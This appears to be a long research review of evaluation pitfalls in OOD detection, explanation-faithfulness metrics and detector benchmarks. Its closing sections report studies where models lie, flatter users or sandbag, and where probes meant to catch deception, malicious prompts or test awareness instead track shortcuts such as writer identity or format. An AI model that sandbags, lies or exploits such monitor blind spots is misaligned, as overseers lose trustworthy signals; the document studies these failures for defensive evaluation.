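Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the test datasets used by more than 100 recent papers, so readers could rarely compare results across papers. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, runs nearly 40 methods on the same tests. It provides separate outliers for tuning, drawn from categories that don't appear in the test. It covers both small images, such as those in CIFAR-10 (ten categories), and the photographs in ImageNet-1K (1,000 categories).

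The benchmark divides outliers into near ones, which are hard to detect, and far ones, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near outliers are other small pictures of objects, and the far ones are digits, textures and scenery. The table shows AUROCs for the three detectors described above and for nearest neighbours, ReAct and ASH. Nearest neighbours uses the distance to the closest training images in feature space. ReAct caps unusually large features, and ASH deletes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

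| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

On ImageNet, ASH beats softmax by more than 10 points (hundredths of AUROC) on far outliers but by only about 2 on near outliers. On CIFAR-10, it does much worse than softmax. Nearest neighbours shows the reverse pattern, since it beats softmax on near outliers only for CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis, which did so well in the 2021 comparison, is not far above chance on near outliers for ImageNet.

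How well a detector works also depends on the type of classifier. ASH and ReAct were the top two on a ResNet, an older design built on convolutions, but both did much worse on vision transformers. The transformers were more accurate (about 81% compared with 76%), but this didn't make outliers easier to detect.

Combining methods helped somewhat. With AugMix, a way of training the classifier on altered copies of each image, ASH reached 0.822 on near outliers, the best score in the benchmark. Softmax with the same training reached 0.775.

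OpenOOD is not wholly neutral, because two of its authors, Yiyou Sun and Yixuan Li, helped invent ReAct, and Li also co-wrote the paper on the energy score. This is a reason for some caution about ReAct's good results, though the energy score does no better than softmax on near outliers in the benchmark.

### New content or new style

An image can differ from the training data in two ways. In a semantic shift, it shows a category the classifier never learned, such as a plane when the classifier was trained only on cats and dogs. In a covariate shift, the category is familiar but the image looks different, as in a blurred photo or a drawing of a dog. Most work on OOD detection has aimed to flag new categories. A detector with that aim should not flag a drawing of a dog, because "dog" is still the right answer.

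Zhang and colleagues ran a second set of tests in which blurred, noisy and stylised images of known categories counted as familiar. On near outliers for ImageNet, most detectors lost more than 10 points, including the softmax baseline, which dropped from 0.760 to 0.608. On far outliers, some detectors still clearly beat the baseline. GradNorm, which scores an image by the gradients it produces in the network, reached 0.835, compared with 0.723 for softmax.

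If detectors react strongly to style, their scores on a test set whose outliers differ in both style and content will overstate how well they detect new content. Suppose the familiar photos come from one website and the photos of new categories come from another whose pictures are sharper. A detector that measured only sharpness could get an excellent AUROC without being able to recognise a new category.

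Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set to separate the two. They took their outliers from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, because its makers gathered all the images in the same way. They then removed every category that might overlap with one in ImageNet-1K, such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with ice cream. They dropped all living things because the category tree is unreliable there. For example, it doesn't place cattle under "herbivore", although the herbivore photos include cattle. They also spent 20 hours picking out categories that people can tell apart by eye, which ruled out violas because they look like violins. This left 31,807 images in 637 categories.

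Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors, including softmax itself, and averaged the results over 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The first two columns below show how well six of the detectors separated ordinary ImageNet photos from outliers, which are images of new categories. The outliers in the first column come from OpenImage-O, a dataset with a different source from ImageNet, and those in the second come from ImageNet-OOD. The last column uses the ImageNet-OOD outliers again but replaces the ordinary photos with drawings, cartoons and other renditions of known categories. ViM combines features with logits, and Max-Cosine is another score based on logits.

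| Detector | New categories, different source | New categories, same source | New categories against renditions of known ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.378 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.363 |

ASH led softmax by 5.5 points when the outliers came from a different source and trailed it by 0.3 points when they came from the same one. ViM's lead of 4.3 points also disappeared with same-source outliers. Of the nine detectors, Max-Cosine had the largest remaining lead, at 0.9 points. In the last column, every detector is below 0.5, meaning it tended to rate a drawing of a known object as more foreign than a photo of an unknown one. Softmax was the least affected, at slightly below 0.5.

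The gains might also have shrunk because the outliers in ImageNet-OOD were more like the training images. To check this, the researchers used a separately trained network to measure how far each image was from its closest match in ImageNet-1K. Among images at equal distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct were still better at flagging renditions of known categories than photos of new ones.

A photo of an ostrich illustrates the effect. Softmax, energy, ViM and ReAct all initially scored it as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on it, the classifier still gave the right answer with 98% confidence, and softmax still scored the photo as more familiar than 95% of those images. Energy scored it as more familiar than only 84% of them, and ViM and ReAct about 61%.

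The researchers also tried the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar data, so its AUROC should be 0.5 on everything. But the detectors scored blurry images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, while staying near 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD. A detector can therefore respond to style even when the network has learned no categories.

ReAct did far worse than softmax on ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of only 0.634, but slightly better than softmax on OpenOOD's near outliers, with 0.774. For ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues used the settings recommended by each detector's inventors and averaged over many networks. For OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings on separate outliers and reported results for one ResNet. ReAct may need tuning for each network, which would make it riskier than softmax, which has nothing to tune.

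### Predicting the classifier's mistakes

Researchers often justify OOD detection as a way to catch silent failures. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues argued in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that anyone with this aim should test whether a detector flags the classifier's errors. On this view, a detector should flag an ordinary photo of a dog if the classifier calls it a cat, and accept a strange drawing of a dog if the classifier labels it correctly.

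The study compared methods from four research fields that had mostly used separate tests. It covered failures on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known categories and new categories. The data included wildlife camera photos and microscope images of tissue. Each method's score was the error rate on the predictions left after rejecting the least confident ones, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. The study computed softmax at high numerical precision because ordinary rounding makes it perform worse.

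No method from the literature beat softmax across the whole range of failures. On a vision transformer classifying ordinary test images from wildlife cameras, the average error was 8.6% with softmax and 18.8% with Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis did better on some new categories. When the classifier was trained on only some of the digits in a set of house numbers and the test included the others, the average error was 12.4% with Mahalanobis and 14.7% with softmax.

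This finding is a little weaker than it sounds, because Jaeger and colleagues used two softmax baselines, and a user would have to know which to choose. One was the plain score, and the other averaged 50 passes through the network with some of its units randomly switched off. Which one did better varied a great deal. On tissue images that differed from the training data, the transformer had an average error of 6.3% with the plain score and 30.4% with the averaged one. The study also left out the energy score.

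Yang and colleagues scored detectors on finding errors, counting every image of a new category as an error. On ImageNet-OOD, softmax had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.831 for energy and 0.659 for Mahalanobis. The maximum logit, a close relative of the energy score, beat softmax by 0.7 points on new categories but lost by 2.8 points on errors. They found that both differences arose because the maximum logit gave higher scores to familiar images that the classifier got wrong, not because it was better at singling out new categories. Those higher scores help on a test for new categories, since the images are from known categories, but they make the classifier's mistakes harder to catch.

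Medical images gave a similar result. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine confidence scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. None consistently beat softmax, nor did the scores that were retested on two other network designs. Combining several networks made the diagnoses more accurate but didn't reliably make the remaining errors easier to spot.

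The softmax score was better than chance on all six datasets, with an AUROC above 0.75. But at a threshold that wrongly sent 20% of correct diagnoses to a doctor, it still missed a very large share of the errors on most of the datasets. The study tested how well methods catch wrong diagnoses and did not include energy or Mahalanobis, so its results don't directly measure how well those detectors find unfamiliar inputs.

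Bernhardt and colleagues used AUROC to judge confidence scores separately from the classifier's accuracy. They avoided the kind of metric that Jaeger and colleagues recommend because a more accurate classifier gets a lower average error on it even if its confidence scores are no better. Jaeger and colleagues reject AUROC because a method that changes the classifier also changes which errors there are to find. Since the two teams disagreed about how to measure success, their agreement about softmax is stronger evidence than either result alone.

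### A benchmark that preserved the order

At least one new test has left the ranking largely unchanged. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained an image generator to produce outliers that resemble the training photos but show no recognisable object. Many look like patches of the original photos in the wrong order. These outliers were harder to detect than standard ones, but models that did well on them also tended to do well on the standard tests.

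On ImageNet, for example, the researchers compared four vision transformers using a softmax-based score. The models' AUROCs were 0.914, 0.905, 0.892 and 0.849 on a standard outlier set, but fell to 0.847, 0.817, 0.806 and 0.770, respectively, on the generated images.

Most of this consistency is in how networks rank, but the other benchmarks mainly compare scores computed on the same network. A stronger transformer can beat a weaker one on every test even if whether softmax or Mahalanobis works better depends on the outliers. Mukhoti and colleagues make one small comparison of scores on ImageNet. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, beat the maximum probability for all four transformers on both outlier sets, by 0.7 to 2 points. But both scores are computed from the same probabilities, so this result is weak evidence that less similar detectors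 would also keep a consistent order.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scoring rules or test sets can't solve the problem. Scores based on logits measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give, and scores based on features measure whether the image's features are far from those of the training images. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. An ambiguous photo of a familiar animal can make the classifier unsure, and the classifier can confidently label a plane "cat" if the plane has the features it uses to tell cats from dogs. The objection applies to softmax as much as to its rivals, though Li and colleagues accept that softmax is still highly competitive.

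They trained a small network on planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537. This shows the failure can happen, but they picked categories that made it likely.

Their test on ImageNet is more general. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar images from outliers, using the images' features and the correct labels. Even with these labels, which no real detector would have, the classifier made many errors on the harder outlier sets. A nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the features. The result is still good evidence that the features often lack the necessary information.

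However, a detector can be useful even if it doesn't directly measure whether an input is out of distribution. ASH's AUROC of 0.957 on far outliers shows that images very different from the training data often produce unusual features or logits.

Features from broader training also seem to help. In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier built on DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabeled images, beat a classifier of the same design trained only on ImageNet labels in every detection test. This fits the claim that ordinary classifiers learn too little about what lies outside their categories, but it also suggests that the problem can be reduced. Li and colleagues reply that larger models and more data don't change what a detector measures.

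Part of their evidence may explain why different detectors lead on different tests. They looked for the directions in feature space that best separated familiar images from a given outlier set. Restricting the Mahalanobis detector to those directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But in one transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding textures and photos of plants and animals. Users therefore can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what the outliers will be.

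## Do measures of explanation quality agree with one another?

Faithfulness metrics often rank explanations differently. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of a classifier's judgment of one sentence from a film review. On one metric, the explanation from LIME, a popular method, came first and the one from word omission, a simpler method, came last. On another metric, they swapped places.

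### Removing features and watching the output fall

All four were attribution explanations, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. These parts, called features, are usually words in a text or patches of an image. Word omission scores a word by how far the classifier's confidence falls when only that word is removed. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, using its weights as the scores.

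Most faithfulness metrics test such an explanation by deletion, as comprehensiveness does: the researcher removes the features ranked highest and sees how far the output falls. A related metric, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), removes features step by step in ranked order and averages the drops:

AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] Σₖ [s(x) − s(x without its top k features)], for k from 0 to L

As before, s is the probability of the original prediction, and L is the number of removals. Suppose the probability starts at 0.90, falls to 0.60 without the top feature and to 0.40 without the top two. The drops are 0, 0.30 and 0.50, so the AOPC is 0.27. If an explanation ranked the same two features in the opposite order, the drops might be 0, 0.10 and 0.50, and the AOPC would be 0.20.

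Researchers can delete a word from a text, but when they remove part of an image they have to fill the gap, and the choice of fill can decide the result. In an invented example, a classifier gives a probability of 0.90 that a photo shows a black cat lying on gravel. Explanation A ranks the cat's body highest, and explanation B ranks the gravel highest.

| Filling | Probability without the cat's body (A) | Probability without the gravel (B) | Explanation that looks better |
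|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.80 | 0.50 | B |
| Random noise | 0.30 | 0.85 | A |

Filling in the cat with black leaves a dark, cat-shaped patch, so the classifier still labels the photo as a cat. Noise looks much like gravel, so replacing the gravel with noise changes little. The filled photos are also unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop because the image is strange rather than because the feature is missing.

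In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem for models that read forms, receipts and other documents. They replaced random parts of the documents with different fillers and measured how much each filler lowered the model's performance. For the image part of the input, an average image lowered performance less than a random one. They chose the fillers that lowered it least, reasoning that every filler removes information, so any extra drop probably comes from the filler's strangeness. This rule could select a poor filler, though, because a filler may also have little effect when it leaves the information in place, as black pixels do when they replace part of a black cat.

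### A test without an answer key

Nobody has a list of correct explanations for a large neural network. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) therefore concludes that researchers can test a metric's reliability (whether it gives consistent results) but not its validity (whether it measures what it should).

Planting a known answer doesn't fully make up for the lack of labels for explanations. A researcher could train a classifier on photos in which a watermark reveals the category, then check whether explanations point to the watermark. But the classifier may have learned to use something else, and then a faithful explanation would fail the test. The choice of metric can also change the ranking of detectors that do have labels, but each of those metrics at least counts real hits and misses. When an explanation scores badly, either the explanation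 or the metric may be at fault.

### Early tests of explanations and metrics

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced an early test of whether explanations meet a minimum standard. The test randomises a trained model's weights and checks that the explanation changes too. Hedström and colleagues note that several other groups later found confounding factors that affect this test. In 2020 Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychometrics to the metrics used to judge explanations. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this study found that metrics for saliency maps, which are heatmaps of important pixels, did not all measure the same notion of faithfulness.

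Chan and colleagues proposed a way to score the metrics themselves. The diagnosticity of a metric F is the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations, u and v:

diagnosticity(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Calculating this seems to require knowing which explanation is more faithful. Chan and colleagues avoided this by making v a set of random scores and taking u from a real method such as LIME or word omission. The real explanation is very likely to be the more faithful one. They proved that if the probability that it is less faithful is at most ε, the estimate is off by at most ε, but they assumed that ε is small and did not measure it.

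They built 8,000 such pairs for each of three text datasets and two classifiers. For BERT, the more accurate classifier, comprehensiveness scored the real explanation higher 77% of the time on average, and sufficiency did so 74% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%. The lowest result was 8%, for a metric that checks whether removing the most important word changes the predicted category. Removing one word usually doesn't change it, so most pairs ended in a tie, which counted against the metric.

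Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, partly because they are fast to compute. But comprehensiveness failed to tell a real explanation from random numbers in almost a quarter of cases, even though this is an easy test. The test may also favor deletion metrics, because word omission finds important words by deleting them.

### MetaQuantus

Hedström and colleagues built a broader test called MetaQuantus, which gives each metric a score from 0 to 1. To measure noise resilience, it adds noise to the image or the network's weights, but too little to change the prediction. A good metric should then give similar scores and rank the explanation methods in the same order. MetaQuantus also adds noise strong enough to change the prediction, which should make the metric's scores worse. Without this second test, a metric that gave every explanation the same score would look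 perfectly resilient.

On ImageNet photos, a deletion metric called Pixel-Flipping scored 0.70, while Faithfulness Correlation scored 0.48. Faithfulness Correlation removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the output falls further when the explanation assigns the set a higher total importance. Its rankings were especially unstable. The researchers used three explanation methods on ImageNet, so a random shuffle would leave each method in its old place a third of the time. After slight noise was added, Faithfulness Correlation kept methods in place 33% to 34% of the time, no better than chance, while Pixel-Flipping kept them in place 71% to 72% of the time. Faithfulness Correlation may be unstable because it chooses pixels at random.

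Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test also scored 0.70. No metric came close to 1, partly because of how MetaQuantus works. It uses a p-value to test whether slight noise has changed a metric's scores. P-values average about 0.5 when two sets of numbers differ only by chance, so even a very good metric would score below 1.

### Disagreement in 2026

Metrics also conflict when language models explain their answers in sentences. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) applied two metrics to explanations that four language models wrote for answers to test questions.

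One metric averages three checks: whether the explanation contains enough information to answer questions based on it, whether the model changes its answer after reading a version rewritten to support a different answer, and whether the model responds that it lacks information after five key words are removed. The other metric uses a single check. The model edits the explanation as little as possible to support a particular different answer, and the explanation passes if the model then switches to that answer. The metrics overlap because both test how the model reacts to a rewritten explanation.

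Even so, they disagreed on an average of 48% of cases for ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The rate ranged from 36% for Mistral 7B to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B. The average across all six datasets in the study was 50%.

These rates depend partly on a cut-off. The three-part metric gives a score between 0 and 1, and Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for that model and dataset. Two metrics that rank every explanation identically would still disagree on half of them if the top quarter counted as faithful under one metric and the top three quarters under the other. Something similar may have happened on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, where the three-part metric was more lenient in 92% of disagreements.

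For Llama 3.3 70B on a sarcasm test, the three-part metric and the single-check metric disagreed on 49% of the 181 explanations. A difference in strictness can't explain this, because 42 explanations passed only the three-part metric and 47 passed only the single-check metric, which makes the two about equally strict.

The choice of metric also affected model accuracy. Dhaini and colleagues used each metric to pick six worked examples, with explanations, to show a model before it answered test questions. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B answered 43% of questions correctly with the examples picked using the three-part metric, but only 8% with those picked using the single-check metric. This doesn't show which metric measures faithfulness better, because an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

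DocXEval, published in October 2026, found more agreement. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on eight document datasets and four models, using 17 metrics, nine of which measure faithfulness. Five of those nine, including AOPC, sufficiency and Faithfulness Correlation, ranked the methods similarly.

Infidelity and monotonicity showed no correlation with the other faithfulness metrics. The version of monotonicity that Saifullah and colleagues used scores an explanation 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction as features change, and 0 otherwise. Even a tiny reversal produces a 0, which is what most explanations got. Infidelity gave nearly the same score to every method except the two based on attention. Scores that barely vary can't correlate meaningfully with other metrics, so they reasonably judged both metrics unsuitable for this setting. Their judgment may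 not apply elsewhere. Chan and colleagues tested a version of monotonicity that reports a correlation instead of a 1 or 0, and its diagnosticity for BERT was 73%.

Faithfulness Correlation agreed well with other metrics in Saifullah and colleagues' study but was unsteady in MetaQuantus, possibly because Saifullah and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets, which smooths out noise, while Hedström and colleagues ranked methods image by image. Metrics may therefore agree on which method is better on average but disagree about a particular explanation, such as the reasons a lender gives one applicant.

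The agreement in DocXEval may also make the metrics look more accurate than they are. Most of the metrics used the same fillers as the explanation methods. Occlusion, the method that did best overall, covers parts of the input and measures how the output changes, much as the deletion metrics do.

### Faulty metrics or an incomplete definition?

Some researchers blame the metrics. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

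In their November 2026 paper, Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that the definition of faithfulness is incomplete. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour, but an explanation that highlights two words doesn't specify what it claims about them. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words alone are enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests. Infidelity tests a third claim, that the scores predict how much the output will change:

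infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial model that gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and removing features 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations. Lower is better for infidelity and sufficiency, and higher is better for comprehensiveness.

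| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different explanation highest. The metrics disagree because the features work in combination. Feature 1 matters most when the other three are present, but keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves a score of just 1. Measurement error can't be the cause, because the calculations are exact.

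On this view, the right metric depends on what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a lender's model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only if both are present. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values, which divides joint effects among the factors involved, gives 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use. A letter giving the applicant the top two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. The letter correctly lists the factors with the largest shares of the score, but it omits the ones the applicant would benefit most from correcting.

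The argument shows that sound metrics can disagree, but not how often this causes disagreement in practice. It does not explain why infidelity gave almost every method the same score in DocXEval, or why slight noise scrambled the rankings from Faithfulness Correlation. Shanklin and colleagues also accept that some choices, such as what should replace a removed feature, could be either part of the claim or a source of measurement error.

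### How to tell the difference

If metrics disagree because they are unreliable, their results should change with irrelevant details, such as slight noise or a fresh run. If they disagree because they test different claims, each metric's results should stay consistent when those details change, and different ways of measuring the same claim should give similar results. By this standard, Faithfulness Correlation was unreliable on ImageNet.

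The evidence from Dhaini and colleagues is harder to classify because their metrics depend on answers from language models, which can vary from one run to the next. Running each metric twice on the same explanations would show how often its result changes. If results changed in, say, 30% of cases, noise could account for much of the 48% disagreement on ECQA. If they almost never changed, the metrics would probably be measuring different things.

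Researchers could also test metrics on a model simple enough to understand completely. Chan and colleagues suggest linear regression. Suppose a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and the filler for a removed feature contributes nothing. Removing a set of features R then lowers the output by C(R), the set's total contribution. Keeping only R lowers it by the contribution of everything else:

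comprehensiveness = C(R)

sufficiency = C(all features) − C(R)

When a model's features do not interact, the explanation with the highest comprehensiveness must also have the lowest sufficiency, so both metrics should rank explanations in the same order. If they disagreed on such a model, at least one would have a calculation error or use a filler that did not remove the feature's contribution. If they agreed at first and diverged only when researchers made the features interact, the disagreement would come from the different claims they test.

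## How much of the drop comes from the authors' own datasets?

The inventors of a detector usually choose its test data, and they often build that data themselves. This can inflate the reported score through selection, shortcuts or narrow coverage. Selection happens when a team tries several versions of a detector, or several datasets, and reports the best result. A shortcut is a surface cue that predicts the right answer in one dataset but is unrelated to the property the detector is meant to detect. With narrow coverage, the detector relies on a real sign of that property, but one that works only for the kind of case in the dataset.

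Suppose a team tests a lie detector on a chatbot that sells cars. If one model wrote all the lies and another wrote all the honest replies, the detector could take a shortcut and score well by recognising each model's style. It could also score well by spotting exaggeration, if the chatbot exaggerates whenever it lies. Exaggeration is a real sign of lying in a sales pitch, but it won't help the detector catch a model that falsely denies knowing something.

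Testing a detector on new conversations with the same chatbot would expose selection, because a lucky result is unlikely to recur. A detector that relies on recognising the style or spotting exaggeration would still do well on that test. Having one model write all the replies would remove the style shortcut, but only testing on a different kind of lie would reveal the narrow coverage.

### Reporting the best of several results

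Suppose a team builds ten versions of a detector, each with a true AUROC of 0.80. With about 250 lies and 250 honest replies to test on, each measured score has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Some versions will score above 0.80 by luck, and the team reports the highest. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean:

expected best score = 0.80 + 1.54 × 0.02 = 0.83

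On fresh data, the winning version's expected score is again 0.80. The team would see a drop of 0.03 even though nobody cheated and the new data is no harder.

This inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, and the best of a hundred would average 0.85. It is much larger on small test sets. With only 25 lies and 25 honest replies, the standard error is about 0.06, and the best of ten versions would average nearly 0.90. In practice the inflation is usually smaller than this, because versions that share a test set tend to get the same examples right by chance.

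The same thing happens on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. A company that could publish only the better score would have gained those places without improving its model. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

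Choosing among datasets can inflate a score more than choosing among versions, because datasets differ in difficulty. For example, a detector might have a true AUROC that averages 0.80 over ten datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If its developers report only the three best results, the reported average will be about 0.91. That score would hold up on new examples from those three datasets and drop only when someone tested the others. An outsider could not distinguish this selection from narrow coverage without a record of everything the team tried.

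### Malicious prompts and the words that give them away

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that detect malicious prompts. They trained each probe in the usual way, to separate one dataset of malicious prompts from one of harmless prompts. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

The researchers then tried naive Bayes, which doesn't use the model's internals. It counts how often each word or short phrase appears in the malicious and harmless training prompts, and combines the counts as if words occurred independently. Its accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00, with most results above 0.95, so vocabulary alone was nearly enough to classify the prompts in these datasets. The probes may have relied on something beyond vocabulary, but their high scores are no evidence that they did.

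The table shows how two probes on Llama 3.1 8B performed on new datasets. Both were trained with harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset.

| Malicious prompts in training | Accuracy on the training sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

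The probes did well on Dolly mainly because they classified most new prompts as harmless. Results were similar for the other six models, and no probe detected more than 44% of the prompts in either malicious dataset. These are accuracies at one threshold, so some of the probes may still have given malicious prompts higher scores than harmless ones.

The form of the prompts may explain part of the failure. Alpaca consists of instructions, whereas ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions. AdvBench also contains instructions, such as a request to suggest ways of obtaining firearms illegally. A probe that had learned to distinguish questions from instructions would make these same mistakes.

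Wang and colleagues tested the role of phrasing more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly accepted only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded the innocent versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes accepted 83% to 100% of them. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

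Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested similar probes on a much broader collection of 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets and holds back a fifth of the prompts at a time, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held back a whole dataset at a time instead, the AUROC fell to 0.912. For probes on three other models, the AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.17.

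Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A classifier given the same activations identified the source dataset correctly 89% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on one dataset with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts still fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the probe had not trained on that source. Fomin also found 14 sparse-autoencoder features that looked like shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.001, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

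Broader training data seems to have helped. Fomin's probe on Llama 3.1 8B recognised 91% of AdvBench without training on it, far more than either probe in the table, but it recognised only 43% of HarmBench. The comparison is also rough because the two studies used different classifiers.

### Detectors that recognise the writer

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a paper by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, isolated a single shortcut. The researchers were looking for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. They trained probes on embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) to separate deceptive from honest writing.

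The probes detected 89% of the sandbagging when the test mixed text from different models, but 2% (95% confidence interval: 0% to 8%) when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model. They could also distinguish one model's honest text from another's. The probes had learned to identify which model wrote the text, which accounts for almost all of the original score.

A method that checks whether a model answers consistently in different contexts caught 67% of the sandbagging with a false positive rate of 5%. The sandbagging was detectable, so the probes failed because of their data.

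Probes that learn from instructions to lie, such as the Apollo probe, may have a related weakness, because their training labels record whether the model was told to lie rather than whether it did. Natarajan and colleagues took the outsized effect of the instructions as a sign that such probes detect an intent to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a control experiment that complicates this interpretation. The researchers inserted replies that gave no answer, and so could not be lies, but the probes still separated honest instructions from deceptive ones. A probe could therefore score well on a dataset where every lie follows an instruction to lie by detecting the instruction.

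*Position* (2026), a paper about standards of evidence in research on misaligned AI, tested the Apollo team's probes on statements that were false but not deceptive. The model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", or translating someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged these replies too.

A better dataset can sometimes remove a shortcut and leave a working detector. Some researchers train probes to detect whether a model recognises that it is taking a test. The usual training data contrasts benchmark questions with ordinary chats, so a probe can succeed by detecting the format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a dataset in which tests and everyday requests each appear both in a rigid benchmark format and as casual text. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the standard probes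 mainly tracked format, but training on paired examples recovered a genuine signal.

### Lies of a kind the detector has not met

The largest test of narrow coverage in lie detection came from Anthropic's fellowship programme in August 2026. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier detectors had failed because researchers had trained them on lies the models would not have told on their own. They therefore used the models' own lies, collecting about 200,000 labelled replies from eight families of open-weight models in 12 settings that tempt models to lie, for example by flattering a user, hiding an ability or inventing a justification for an answer.

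They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie, using half of the lie types for training and holding out the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. About a quarter of the labels changed on review, but unreliable labels alone would not explain why the same detectors did so well on the lie types used in training.

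Detectors sometimes worked on lies they weren't trained on. One trained on models denying they could handle pictures made of text characters also worked on models pretending to be bad at chess, and both lies involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and those trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie.

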